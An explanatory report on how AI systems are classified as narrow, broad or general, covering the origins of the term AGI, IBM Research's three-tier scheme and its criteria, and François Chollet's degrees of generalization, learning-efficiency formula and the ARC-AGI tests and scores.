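# Narrow, Broad and General AI: The Three-Tier Classification and the Dispute over a Continuum

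## What narrow AI and general AI mean

Narrow AI and general AI are terms for sorting artificial intelligence systems by the range of tasks they can do. A narrow AI is built or trained for one task, such as playing chess, or a few related tasks. A general AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would have the intellectual range of a human being, including the ability to learn tasks that nobody had prepared it for. In 2017 IBM Research added a middle tier, broad AI, for systems that work across many tasks but lack general intelligence. Some researchers expect narrow systems to become general ones through gradual improvement and widening, but the podcast host Byron Reese and others hold that the two are unrelated technologies with no continuum between them.

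### The basic terms, with chess as the example

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine, a program that only plays chess. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable values called weights. The version that Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen used in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) has 240 million weights. The network's input is 64 items, one for each square of the board, so it cannot take in a French sentence. Its output is a preference among the legal moves and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

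A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many tasks, usually by giving it written instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are examples. Each can translate a letter, write a computer program or choose a chess move.

In this report, a task is a kind of work with some standard of success, such as choosing a chess move or translating a German sentence into English. A domain is a family of related tasks. For example, the domain of board games includes playing chess, Go and checkers, and the domain of medical images includes reading X-rays and skin photographs.

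Training is how a system gets its abilities from examples. In deep learning, the method behind today's models, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Leela's examples are chess positions. A general-purpose model trains on very large, varied collections of text, and often on images and sound too. Some narrow systems had little or no training of this kind. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions with a formula its engineers had worked out by hand.

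Generalization means performing well on cases or tasks that differ from those met in training. A chess game soon reaches a position that no one has played before, and a good engine still finds a good move, so it generalizes to new cases of a familiar task. Generalizing to new tasks is much harder. The network in the chess engine Leela cannot produce a checkers move at all, even though both games use the same board.

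Transfer is improvement on one task that results from training on another. Bhaskar and colleagues give a small example with Queen, a model they built by joining Leela's chess network to a small language model. Before teaching Queen to recommend moves, they drilled it on questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a given file. After the first round of training on recommendations, it had a chess rating of 1782, compared with 514 for a version that had skipped the drills. This is not a clean case of transfer, because the language model also first learned to read the chess network's signals during the drills.

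These ratings use the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against opponents of known strength. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against eight engines. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster. Leela's network alone is rated 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). This narrow system is useless for anything but chess, but it plays chess far better than either model. By the usual Elo formula, its 786-point lead over Gemini means it would take about 99% of the points in a match.

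General-purpose models have only recently begun to play chess this well. When Kolasani and colleagues tested an earlier generation for *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one model, OpenAI's o3, did better than the average chess.com user, whose rating was about 611. The two studies tie their ratings to different websites, so subtracting one from the other would not measure the improvement, but the newer models clearly play better.

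*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model can be made to play chess. At each turn the model receives the position and the earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves. If it answers with an illegal move, it is told only that the move was illegal, and after four failed attempts it loses the game. The researchers added no chess training and no outside tools. On a scale that puts the weakest model at zero, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 1325 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 236. Both are general-purpose models, so the label is a poor guide to how well a model does any one task. The scores also don't measure transfer, because the models' training text very probably includes chess books and recorded games, and a score cannot separate what a model learned from those from what it carried over from elsewhere.

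A general-purpose model is also not the same as a general AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned readers not to confuse the two, and noted that several existing models already met its definition of general-purpose AI. By 2026 such models handled many kinds of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for example, presents one model for software engineering, science, web browsing and office work. This breadth does not establish whether any of these models has the intellectual range of a person.

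Whether a system is narrow depends on what counts as a single task, so the boundary is less clear than the chess example suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classes self-driving cars as narrow, although driving involves seeing, predicting and steering. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* gives predicting protein structures as an example of a narrow task. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, under general-purpose AI, on the grounds that people can adapt such models to several kinds of problem in biology. ChatGPT has also been classified both ways. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* calls it narrow because it is limited to "the single task of text-based chat". By that standard almost any system would be narrow, since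 people can present nearly any intellectual task as a text chat.

### Where the two terms came from

The founders of the field did not need the word "general", because most of them were pursuing general intelligence. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, from which the name "artificial intelligence" comes, rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (quoted in Bergmann and Downie, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, 2024). Soon afterwards Herbert Simon, one of the founders, and his colleagues wrote a program called General Problem Solver. It kept its search method separate from the problem description, so that the same method could be used on different puzzles.

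AI research progressed mostly on single problems. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who helped choose the term AGI, told the Intel podcast InTechnology that, in his view, the field had become one of narrow AI. Researchers took one problem that seemed to require intelligence and worked out how to automate it. His example is Deep Blue, which played chess but could not play checkers. Voss credits its chess ability to the ingenuity of its engineers. He wanted the term AGI to mark a return to the founders' aim of building machines that learn and reason as people do.

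Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, as he recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011). He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel was no longer sure whether the idea had been Legg's or Voss's. He also said that "broad AI" and "wide AI" had been candidates, so "broad" could have named the top of the scale rather than its middle. "General intelligence" appealed partly because it echoed psychology, where the general factor, or *g*, stands for what IQ tests are supposed to measure.

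After the book appeared in 2005, Goertzel learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before him. Gubrud was writing about future arms races in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He used the phrase for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind.

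"Narrow AI" was already in use by then. By Goertzel's own account, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was contrasting it with "strong AI" at the time, though Bergmann and Downie credit the term to Goertzel. Goertzel and his colleagues changed the other term in the pair. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes a narrow AI as one whose intelligence is tied to specific tasks and which cannot apply what it has learned in a very different context. In practice, it adds, someone usually has to reprogram such a system when its task changes slightly.

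There is no equally practical way to recognize general AI. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* notes that people mean different things by human-level intelligence and that no universally accepted test exists. Goertzel does not take "general" literally, since every real system, including a human being, learns some things much better than others. He thinks unlimited generality is impossible with limited time and computing power.

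### Weak AI, strong AI and superintelligence

Goertzel disliked Kurzweil's term "strong AI" partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given it another meaning. Searle used it for the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", as quoted by Bergmann and Downie. He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is only a useful tool for studying the mind.

Searle argued against strong AI in 1980 with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside send in questions in Chinese. The person inside understands none of the Chinese, but by following the instructions can send back answers that pass for those of a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, which philosophers still dispute. His argument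 applies whether the questions cover one subject or many.

How broad an AI's abilities are is therefore a separate question from whether it has a mind. A chess engine that somehow had experiences would still be a narrow AI. A machine with no inner life that could learn any job a person can would be a general AI, though Searle would not grant it a mind. When Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", he said that such systems did not have to be conscious. Popular explainers often merge the two distinctions anyway. IBM, for example, gives "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and "strong AI" as another name for AGI.

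The same IBM page sets out a popular list of three types: narrow AI, general AI and super AI. Super AI, or superintelligence, would surpass human beings across the whole range of thought. A system that is superhuman at only one task, as Deep Blue was at chess in 1997, does not qualify. This list has no tier between narrow and general AI, which is where IBM Research places broad AI. Its additional category is above the human level instead. Because IBM has published both lists, a reader who sees "the three types of AI" has to check which one the writer means.

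### Three meanings of "continuum"

Goertzel reports that the field is far from a consensus on whether narrow and general AI lie on a continuum. He is among those who think building a general intelligence is a different kind of task from building a narrow one. Many people who came to the subject through the recent successes of neural networks expect steady improvements to current systems to produce general intelligence. The two groups can easily misunderstand each other, because the claim that narrow and general AI lie on one continuum can mean at least three things.

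The claim that narrow and general AI lie on a continuum can mean that they have a shared scale, where a single measure ranks both and general systems rank higher. It can also mean that they have a shared path, where improving and extending narrow systems will eventually produce general ones. Or it can mean that they have a shared mechanism, where both work in the same basic way. These names are not standard in the field, and this report uses them only to distinguish the claims.

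Lamps show that one of these claims can be true without the others, because they can share a scale without sharing a mechanism or a path of development. A candle gives roughly 12 lumens of light and a common household LED bulb about 800, so both can be ranked by brightness. Most of a candle's light comes from hot soot glowing in the flame, whereas an LED gives off light when electrons drop to a lower energy inside a semiconductor. LEDs came out of research on semiconductors, not from the centuries of work on wax and wicks that made candles burn more cleanly.

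A series of small changes can also lead from one mechanism to another. Nineteenth-century shipbuilders put steam engines into sailing ships, relied on them increasingly, and eventually left out the sails. Each ship differed only modestly from the one before, but the source of power changed from wind to steam. Proof that narrow and general AI work differently would therefore not rule out a path from one to the other.

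Elo ratings put Leela's network and Gemini on the same scale. Unlike the lamps, these two kinds of system also share a mechanism at the level of network type, because Leela's network is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies most leading general-purpose models. But developers arrived at general-purpose models by training networks on huge amounts of text, not by making chess engines stronger. The Elo scale also covers only one game. A shared scale for narrow and general AI would have to rank systems over many unlike tasks, and a chess engine's Elo rating of 2987 would count for very little on it.

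## IBM's three tiers: narrow, broad and general AI

The three-tier classification comes from IBM Research. Dario Gil (2017), then one of its vice presidents, presented it on two slides. One is a timeline from narrow AI through broad AI to general AI, which Gil dated to "2050 and beyond". The other lists the criteria for each tier.

### How IBM defined the tiers

In Gil's list, a narrow AI works on a single task in a single domain, with superhuman accuracy and speed on certain tasks. A broad AI works on many tasks in many domains. It is also "distributed", "explainable" and multimodal, meaning that it handles several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. A general AI learns and reasons across domains and has broad autonomy.

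A system can work in many domains without learning across them. Suppose a company puts a chess engine, a translation program and an X-ray reader behind a single menu. The product covers three domains and takes in both text and images, but nothing it learns from X-rays can improve its chess. Cross-domain learning requires transfer from one domain to another, so on this reading even a very large collection of separate skills may not be general.

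The scheme's best-known advocate was David Cox, a neuroscientist who became IBM's director of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in 2018. In a 2019 interview with Byron Reese on the podcast Voices in AI, Cox credited the three tiers to IBM's Global Technology Outlook, the company's annual forecasting exercise. He thought that just adding adjectives to "AI" made the debate much clearer.

Cox's definitions differ slightly from Gil's. He applied "narrow" to all of deep learning and machine learning as they then stood, so his term covered a technology as well as single systems. Broad AI would be interpretable, work with different kinds of data and draw on knowledge from other sources. General AI could decide for itself what it wanted to do.

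The lab published its own version on the web page *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*. Its examples of narrow AI are chess, Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, voice assistance, debate, translation and image classification. Broad AI would combine several streams of data, learn more efficiently and flexibly, and move between tasks and domains. General AI would be capable of complex reasoning and full autonomy. The lab was more cautious than Gil about when general AI would arrive. It mentioned that some scientists expected it around 2050 but called this "little more than guesswork".

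All three of these definitions require a general AI to be autonomous, but none requires it to have the intellectual range of a human being, which is what the term usually means. A machine that could learn any job a person can, but only when told to, would be a general AI in the usual sense but would fail Cox's test.

In November 2019, Gil and Green's *The Future of Computing* gave a fourth version, which made the amount of data part of the distinction. It described narrow AI as needing vast quantities of labeled data to learn a single specialized task. Labeled data are examples paired with the right answer, such as photographs marked with the names of the objects in them. Broad AI would learn from small quantities of data and combine learning with reasoning. The chess, translation and X-ray product would not count as broad AI under this definition, because each of its parts still needs its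 own large training set.

### Why IBM wanted a middle tier

Broad AI was a research target as well as a category. In the 2017 announcement of the joint lab, MIT promised AI systems that would "move beyond specialized tasks" and keep learning. Gil's slides list the lab's topics, including learning continuously, learning several tasks and learning from small data. These three are close to the criteria he and others gave for the middle tier.

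The interest in small data came from IBM's customers, which are mostly businesses. John R. Smith, an IBM researcher, told CVPR Daily (2018), the newspaper of a computer-vision conference, that deep learning had succeeded on a few problems with large amounts of data, whereas businesses have very many problems with small amounts of data. A developer can find millions of photographs of dogs, for example, but a factory may have only a few dozen recordings of a rare fault in one of its machines. Another factory with different machines would need a different model.

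Smith wanted more transfer, so that a system trained on one problem would need less data for the next. He also wanted reasoning to make better use of existing knowledge. He called this group of problems broad AI, but admitted that the term was not necessarily accepted.

Cost was another reason. Sriram Raghavan, vice president of IBM Research AI, told Business Insider that organizations were unlikely to "spend six months and a few hundred million dollars" on every model they needed. He wanted models that could each handle many tasks with much less data. He expected this to take decades because researchers would have to invent new techniques.

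Explainability was on the list for a similar practical reason. In *Testimony of Dario Gil* (2017), given to a US Senate subcommittee, Gil pointed out that a doctor who relies on an AI system may have to justify a diagnosis to regulators or in a liability dispute. Smith also used the example of a doctor, saying that a model might be accurate, but doctor and patient may not be able to rely on it if neither can understand how it reaches its recommendations. He included bias in training and model security among the other problems of broad AI.

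Cox also found the middle tier useful for keeping consciousness out of the discussion. When Reese asked whether simple AI systems might already feel some form of pain, Cox replied that such questions were why the distinction between broad and general AI was helpful. He said nobody at IBM or MIT was working on a system that could feel pain or pleasure. He thought machines as intelligent as people might appear within our lifetimes, but doubted that anyone should want to build one that could suffer. In the meantime, he saw plenty of room to improve AI without trying to make it conscious.

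Cox's answer reasonably describes the lab's work, but it ties general AI to consciousness, which is a separate question from breadth and is not among Gil's criteria. Adding consciousness makes the gap between broad and general AI look wider than it would if the two differed only in ability.

### Cox's answer on incremental improvement

Reese suggested to Cox that broad AI was an incremental improvement on narrow AI, made by using existing techniques in bigger and smarter ways, and not a junior version of general AI. Cox said no, and compared the lab's approach to pressing a reset button while keeping the things that worked. A year earlier, in Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs*, he had also said that the lab could not "just chase incremental progress" and had to invent new paradigms.

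Cox thought that deep learning was good at finding statistical patterns but missed the structure behind them. His example was *Le Déjeuner en fourrure*, a fur-covered cup, saucer and spoon in the Museum of Modern Art in New York. He told Reese that many of the best image classifiers of the time identified it as a teddy bear or something similar. They responded to the texture, and the closest match in their training data was a teddy bear. A person who has never seen a furry cup recognizes the shape of a cup and notices that the material is strange.

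In the Xconomy interview, Cox made the same point about dogs. A classifier might guess from the texture of fur that a picture contains a dog. He wanted a system that could represent a dog's parts, how they fit together and can move, and what the dog might do next.

Cox expected to get there with neuro-symbolic hybrids, which join neural networks to symbolic AI, the older approach in which a program represents facts as explicit symbols and applies logical rules to them. If a hybrid had to count the red blocks in a photograph, for example, its neural network could turn the image into a list of objects with their colors and positions, and its symbolic program could then count the red blocks in the list. The same program could answer a new question, such as whether any red block is to the left of a ball, by applying different rules to the same list.

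Cox also explained why this had not already worked. Neural networks became powerful only when enough data and computing power were available to train them, and symbolic methods, in his view, had needed neural networks to handle messy inputs such as photographs. IBM researchers and Josh Tenenbaum's laboratory at MIT had already built some early hybrids. These were simple systems, as Cox acknowledged, so they offered only weak evidence that the method would lead to broad AI.

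By answering "No", Cox therefore rejected the simplest kind of shared path, in which small improvements to narrow systems produce broad ones. His answer still leaves room for some shared mechanism, because broad systems would use neural networks for part of their work. He did not say whether broad AI would lead to general AI. When Reese raised the stronger claim that narrow and general AI are unrelated technologies, Cox agreed only in part.

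Gil and Green also expected the move to broad AI to come through neuro-symbolic systems. This forecast about method could be wrong even if systems with the promised abilities arrive, because a purely neural model that worked across many domains and learned new tasks from a few examples would meet most of their description of broad AI.

### Criteria that do not measure breadth

Several of IBM's criteria, most clearly explainability, have little to do with the range of tasks a system can do. A program that refuses a loan whenever the applicant's income is below a fixed amount is extremely narrow, but anyone can explain its decisions. Business Insider reported that IBM had released a set of algorithms, Explainability 360, that show which information led a model to a decision. For a refused loan, they can also show what would have changed the result, but using them doesn't increase the range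 of tasks the loan model can do.

Autonomy can also be independent of breadth. IBM's explainer on the types of AI discusses the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner under the applications of narrow AI. A Roomba finds its own way around a home, but it only cleans floors. A general-purpose model can do far more kinds of work, but in its ordinary chat form it does nothing until someone writes to it. Gil's phrase "broad autonomy" presumably excludes the Roomba, since it suggests acting alone in many kinds of situation. But the phrase doesn't specify whether the system must choose its own goals, as Cox's definition requires, or only work unsupervised on goals that people give it.

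The lab's definition of narrow AI requires superhuman performance. Read strictly, it excludes a beginner's chess program that loses to children, even though that program is as narrow as Leela. The program is certainly not broad or general AI either, so it fits none of the three tiers.

"Distributed" is harder to judge because Gil did not define it on the slide. In his Senate testimony he described AI computation in sensors, phones and vehicle parts as well as in data centers, so he may have meant AI that runs across many devices. Where the computing happens has no direct bearing on the number of tasks.

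The table below applies Gil's criteria to three systems. The chess engine is Leela's neural network, and the image classifier is the kind Cox criticized in 2019. The third is an agent, a general-purpose model that uses software tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work this way.

| Gil's criterion | Chess engine | Image classifier, 2019 | General-purpose agent, late 2026 |
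|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: single task, single domain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow: superhuman on certain tasks | Yes | On some standard tests, but not on unusual images | Yes |
| Broad: many tasks, many domains | No | No | Yes |
| Broad: multimodal | No | No | Yes |
| Broad: distributed | Yes, in training | Yes, if it runs on many phones | Yes, if several copies share the work |
| Broad: explainable | Partly: it rates moves but gives no reasons | Partly, with added tools | Partly: it gives reasons, but they may not be the real ones |
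| General: learns and reasons across domains | No | No | Reasons across domains; how far it learns across them is in dispute |
| General: broad autonomy | No | No | Works alone for long periods, on goals that people set |

The chess engine meets both criteria for narrow AI. It also meets one for broad AI, because volunteers around the world supplied the computing power for its training games, but this does not make it any better at a second task. The classifier is narrow on any sensible reading, although whether it counts as "superhuman" depends heavily on the choice of test images, as the furry cup shows.

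The agent's results span all three tiers. Mukunda (2026) recalls in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve this problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Under Gil's criteria, the result counts as superhuman performance on a specific task, which is a mark of narrow AI. It is also evidence of autonomy, in the sense of working for a long time without step-by-step direction, although mathematicians had chosen the problem.

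Within the middle tier, the agent is weakest on explainability. Unlike a chess engine, it can write a clear account of why it did something. But this account is another output of the network, not a record of its internal calculations, and may not match them. Cox told Reese in 2019 that researchers did not fully understand how even simple neural networks work. A hospital that needed the actual grounds for a diagnosis could not take the agent's written reasons as proof of them.

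If a system must meet every criterion for a tier, the agent is neither narrow, because it does many tasks, nor broad, because it is only partly explainable. If the number and variety of tasks determine the tier, it is at least broad. The second rule is better for a classification meant to run from narrow to general. Gil's longer list makes more sense as a specification of what IBM's business customers needed, since a bank or hospital has good reason to want explanations from a system of any breadth.

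Gil and Green's version avoids part of the problem by moving explainability out of broad AI and into a separate goal, "Trusted AI", along with fairness, robustness and transparency. Broad AI is then the ability to work across many tasks and domains, use several kinds of data, learn from small amounts of data, and reason. The machine-learning researcher Sepp Hochreiter later defined broad AI differently, focusing on the ability to handle new tasks.

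Smith and Raghavan's small-data criterion is still ambiguous for general-purpose models. Developers train such a model on far more data than any chess engine needs, but the trained model can often do a new task from a few examples in the user's instructions, or from none. For the factory with a few dozen recordings of a fault, the relevant measure is the data needed for each additional task, and by that measure a general-purpose model is much closer to what Smith and Raghavan wanted.

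### What became of the three tiers

Some of the abilities that IBM assigned to broad AI appeared sooner than Raghavan had expected. In 2020, OpenAI launched GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It could do a wide range of language tasks without extensive further training, according to IBM's *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024; updated August 2026). GPT-3 worked only with text and was often unreliable, so it met only part of IBM's description. But it was a single model doing many tasks, which was the main thing Raghavan had asked for.

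On April 29, 2026, MIT and IBM announced that their joint lab would become the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and add quantum computing to its work on AI. The announcement, MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026), cites the spread of AI into mainstream use as one of the changes that led to the new lab. The joint lab's first phase, which ended that year, funded more than 210 projects and led to more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, according to the lab's history page.

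That page, now dated 2017–2026, still contains the three definitions. It presents them as the framework of the lab's "first iteration", but still describes broad AI in the present tense: it "is next", and "We're just entering this frontier". The lab ended its first phase without announcing on the page that it or anyone else had achieved broad AI.

IBM has kept many of the same aims under other names. In a later roadmap for its AI products, it forecasts systems that learn continually and efficiently from several kinds of data and adapt to new situations, which is close to the lab's description of broad AI. However, IBM attributes these abilities to "unified neural architectures", while Cox had expected them to come from combining neural networks with symbolic programs. IT Jungle (2025) described IBM as very interested in automating businesses with generative AI but spending little time on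 general AI (AGI).

IBM's public explainers no longer include the broad tier. On its page about types of AI, IBM classifies ChatGPT as narrow AI, calls narrow AI "the only type of AI that exists today" and says it cannot perform outside its defined task. This is hard to reconcile with IBM's history page, which describes GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, as doing many kinds of language work.

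Bergmann and Downie give a better argument for the narrow label on IBM's page about AGI, which the company updated in July 2026. They write that even when a language model such as GPT-4 does an apparently new task, it stays close to its main task of predicting the next word. They add that models that also handle images and speech have a finite list of core skills from their training data and cannot learn to drive a car. These are better reasons to deny that such models are general than to call them narrow, because predicting the next word is how a model produces a translation, a computer program or a chess move, which are different tasks for its users.

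Bergmann and Downie leave room for AI between narrow and general. They call "nearly all" current AI narrow, which allows for exceptions. They also suggest that current multimodal models could be "intermediate steps" on one possible route to general AI, in which developers combine separate narrow tools into a single system. Their page doesn't name this intermediate position, although Gil's timeline did in 2017.

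## Breadth as the ability to handle new tasks

IBM's definitions mostly sort AI systems by how many tasks and domains they cover. A rival approach sorts them by how well they handle tasks nobody prepared them for. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, developed this approach in detail and gave it a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He traced the disagreement to the field's early years. Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI covers tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Another definition, which the researcher José Hernández-Orallo paraphrased from John McCarthy, covers tasks that machines "have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

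Chollet preferred the second kind of definition because developers can raise a system's skill at a known task without making it any better at new ones. One way is to add data. For example, a program could store situations from a video game, each with a suitable action, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited recorded play, it could master any video game but would still be useless for everything else.

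The other way is to build in knowledge. In the 1960s, Evans's program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet credits such results to the programmers, who work out the general solution themselves and write it as code.

Skill is misleading partly because in a person it would be evidence of broader abilities. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that also work for other things. A chess engine can play just as well without those abilities. Chollet therefore thought that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". His example from 2019 was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only 16 of the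 game's more than 100 characters.

### Chollet's degrees of generalization

Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalization:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its designer has fully worked out | A tic-tac-toe program that goes through every possible position |
| Local, or "robustness" | New cases of one task, or of a fixed set of known tasks | An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
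| Broad, or "flexibility" | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not foresee, without further human help | A car that can drive itself anywhere; a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, in many domains | Human beings, and possibly other intelligent species |

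In 2019 he put deep learning at the local level, and thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad one.

"Broad" means something different here than in IBM's scheme. A car that can drive anywhere has broad generalization, but IBM would not call it broad AI because it works in a single domain. IBM would call the imagined chess, translation and X-ray product broad because it covers three domains, but its generalization is local, since each part can handle only new cases of its own task.

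It also matters whether a task is new to the program's developer or only to the program. The puzzles that ANALOGY solved may have been new to the program, but Evans knew what kind of puzzle to expect. To avoid mistaking a programmer's foresight for the program's flexibility, Chollet wanted to measure what he called developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before.

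The four degrees resemble the way psychologists organize human abilities. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the bottom layer consists of skills at specific tasks. The middle layer consists of broad abilities, such as working with spatial patterns, that help with many related tasks. The top layer is the general factor, which researchers infer because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Chollet matched local generalization with the bottom layer, broad with the middle and extreme with the top. The resemblance is not evidence that AI abilities are organized in the same way, because psychologists derived their layers from the test scores of many people, while Chollet's degrees follow from definitions.

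Even the top layer has limits. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well would probably also tend to swim and throw well, but even the fittest athlete could not survive on Venus. Human minds are specialized too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

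Chollet concluded that general intelligence is a spectrum. He therefore accepted that narrow and general AI could be placed on one scale, provided that the scale covers a stated range of tasks. He expected no progress toward general AI from making a game-playing system better at its game, but thought that researchers who aimed directly at generality might gradually build systems that handle as wide a range of tasks as a human can.

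### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet's scale is the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. For a single task, his formula comes to this:

score = value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls the scope. Results can depend on which training examples the system happens to get. The full formula therefore weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score.

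Skill is the average result on new cases of the task after training. Chollet attributes skill to the "skill program" that learning produces, such as a network that can play one game, and intelligence to the process that produces the program. Value is a weight for how much people care about the task, and it also makes scores from different tasks comparable. To measure human-like intelligence, one would give a value of zero to tasks that play no part in human life.

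The other three terms are calculated from the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that does the task well enough is 1,000 bits long. Priors are the share of this program that the system contains before training. If someone who could draw on the untrained system would need only 800 more bits to write the program, the priors are 0.2.

Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured as a share of the same 1,000 bits. Repeated information counts only if the system failed to absorb it earlier. A slow learner therefore builds up more experience than a fast one to reach the same result, and the total can exceed 1.

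Generalization difficulty is the share of the program needed for the test that is still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets every training example right. It is zero if that shortest program also works on the test. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. Suppose the training examples are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and the right label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

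In this example with invented numbers, two systems attempt the same ten tasks. Each task has a value of 1, and skill counts as 1 once a system does the task well enough. Developers have built most of the answers into the first system, the Collector, but it learns slowly and has to receive the missing information six times. The second system, the Learner, starts with little built in and fails at four of the tasks.

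| | Collector | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can do after training | 10 | 6 |
| Generalization difficulty of each | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Priors for each | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Experience with each | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Score on each task it can do | 0.1 ÷ 2.0 = 0.05 | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Average over all ten tasks | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The Collector has more skills, but the Learner's score is 12 times as high. Chollet would consider it fairer to compare them only on tasks that both can learn, and on those six tasks the Learner's score is 20 times as high. A company that needs exactly these ten tasks done should still buy the Collector. Chollet accepts this because he thinks skill is the right measure when the task is the goal.

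Applying the formula to a general-purpose model is harder, because it is unclear where priors end and experience begins. One reasonable choice is to treat the trained model as the starting point and the user's instructions and examples as the experience. Everything relevant in the training data then counts as priors. Under Chollet's definition, irrelevant knowledge has almost no effect on the score, so having trained on poetry barely lowers a model's score for learning a new board game. Every similar game in the training data does lower it, but nobody knows how much of the solution those games supplied.

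Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because proving that a program is the shortest one for a task requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these may run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Chollet suggested using approximations. He also thought that measuring prior knowledge in full was impractical, so he recommended comparing only systems with similar priors.

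### The ARC-AGI tests and the current scores

Chollet's practical substitute was a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must construct the second, including working out its height and width. Every cell must be correct, and the test-taker has three attempts.

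ARC's design tries to control the terms of the formula because it cannot measure them. To limit priors, the puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only ideas that people may be born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. To limit experience, the puzzles come with an average of only 3.3 example pairs each. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. But the score is only the percentage of puzzles a system solves, so ARC measures skill at unfamiliar puzzles rather than the efficiency in the formula.

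Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured how difficult the generalization was, or shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. He designed the puzzles to test broad rather than extreme generalization, so even a perfect score would put a system only on the third of his four levels. He suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC would have a range close to that of human thought, but called this highly speculative.

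The ARC Prize Foundation now runs three versions of ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI-1 is the original test, and ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to explore, work out the goal, predict the effects of its moves and plan. The best scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

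| Test | Best score | System |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | Several, including GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, with saved reasoning | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

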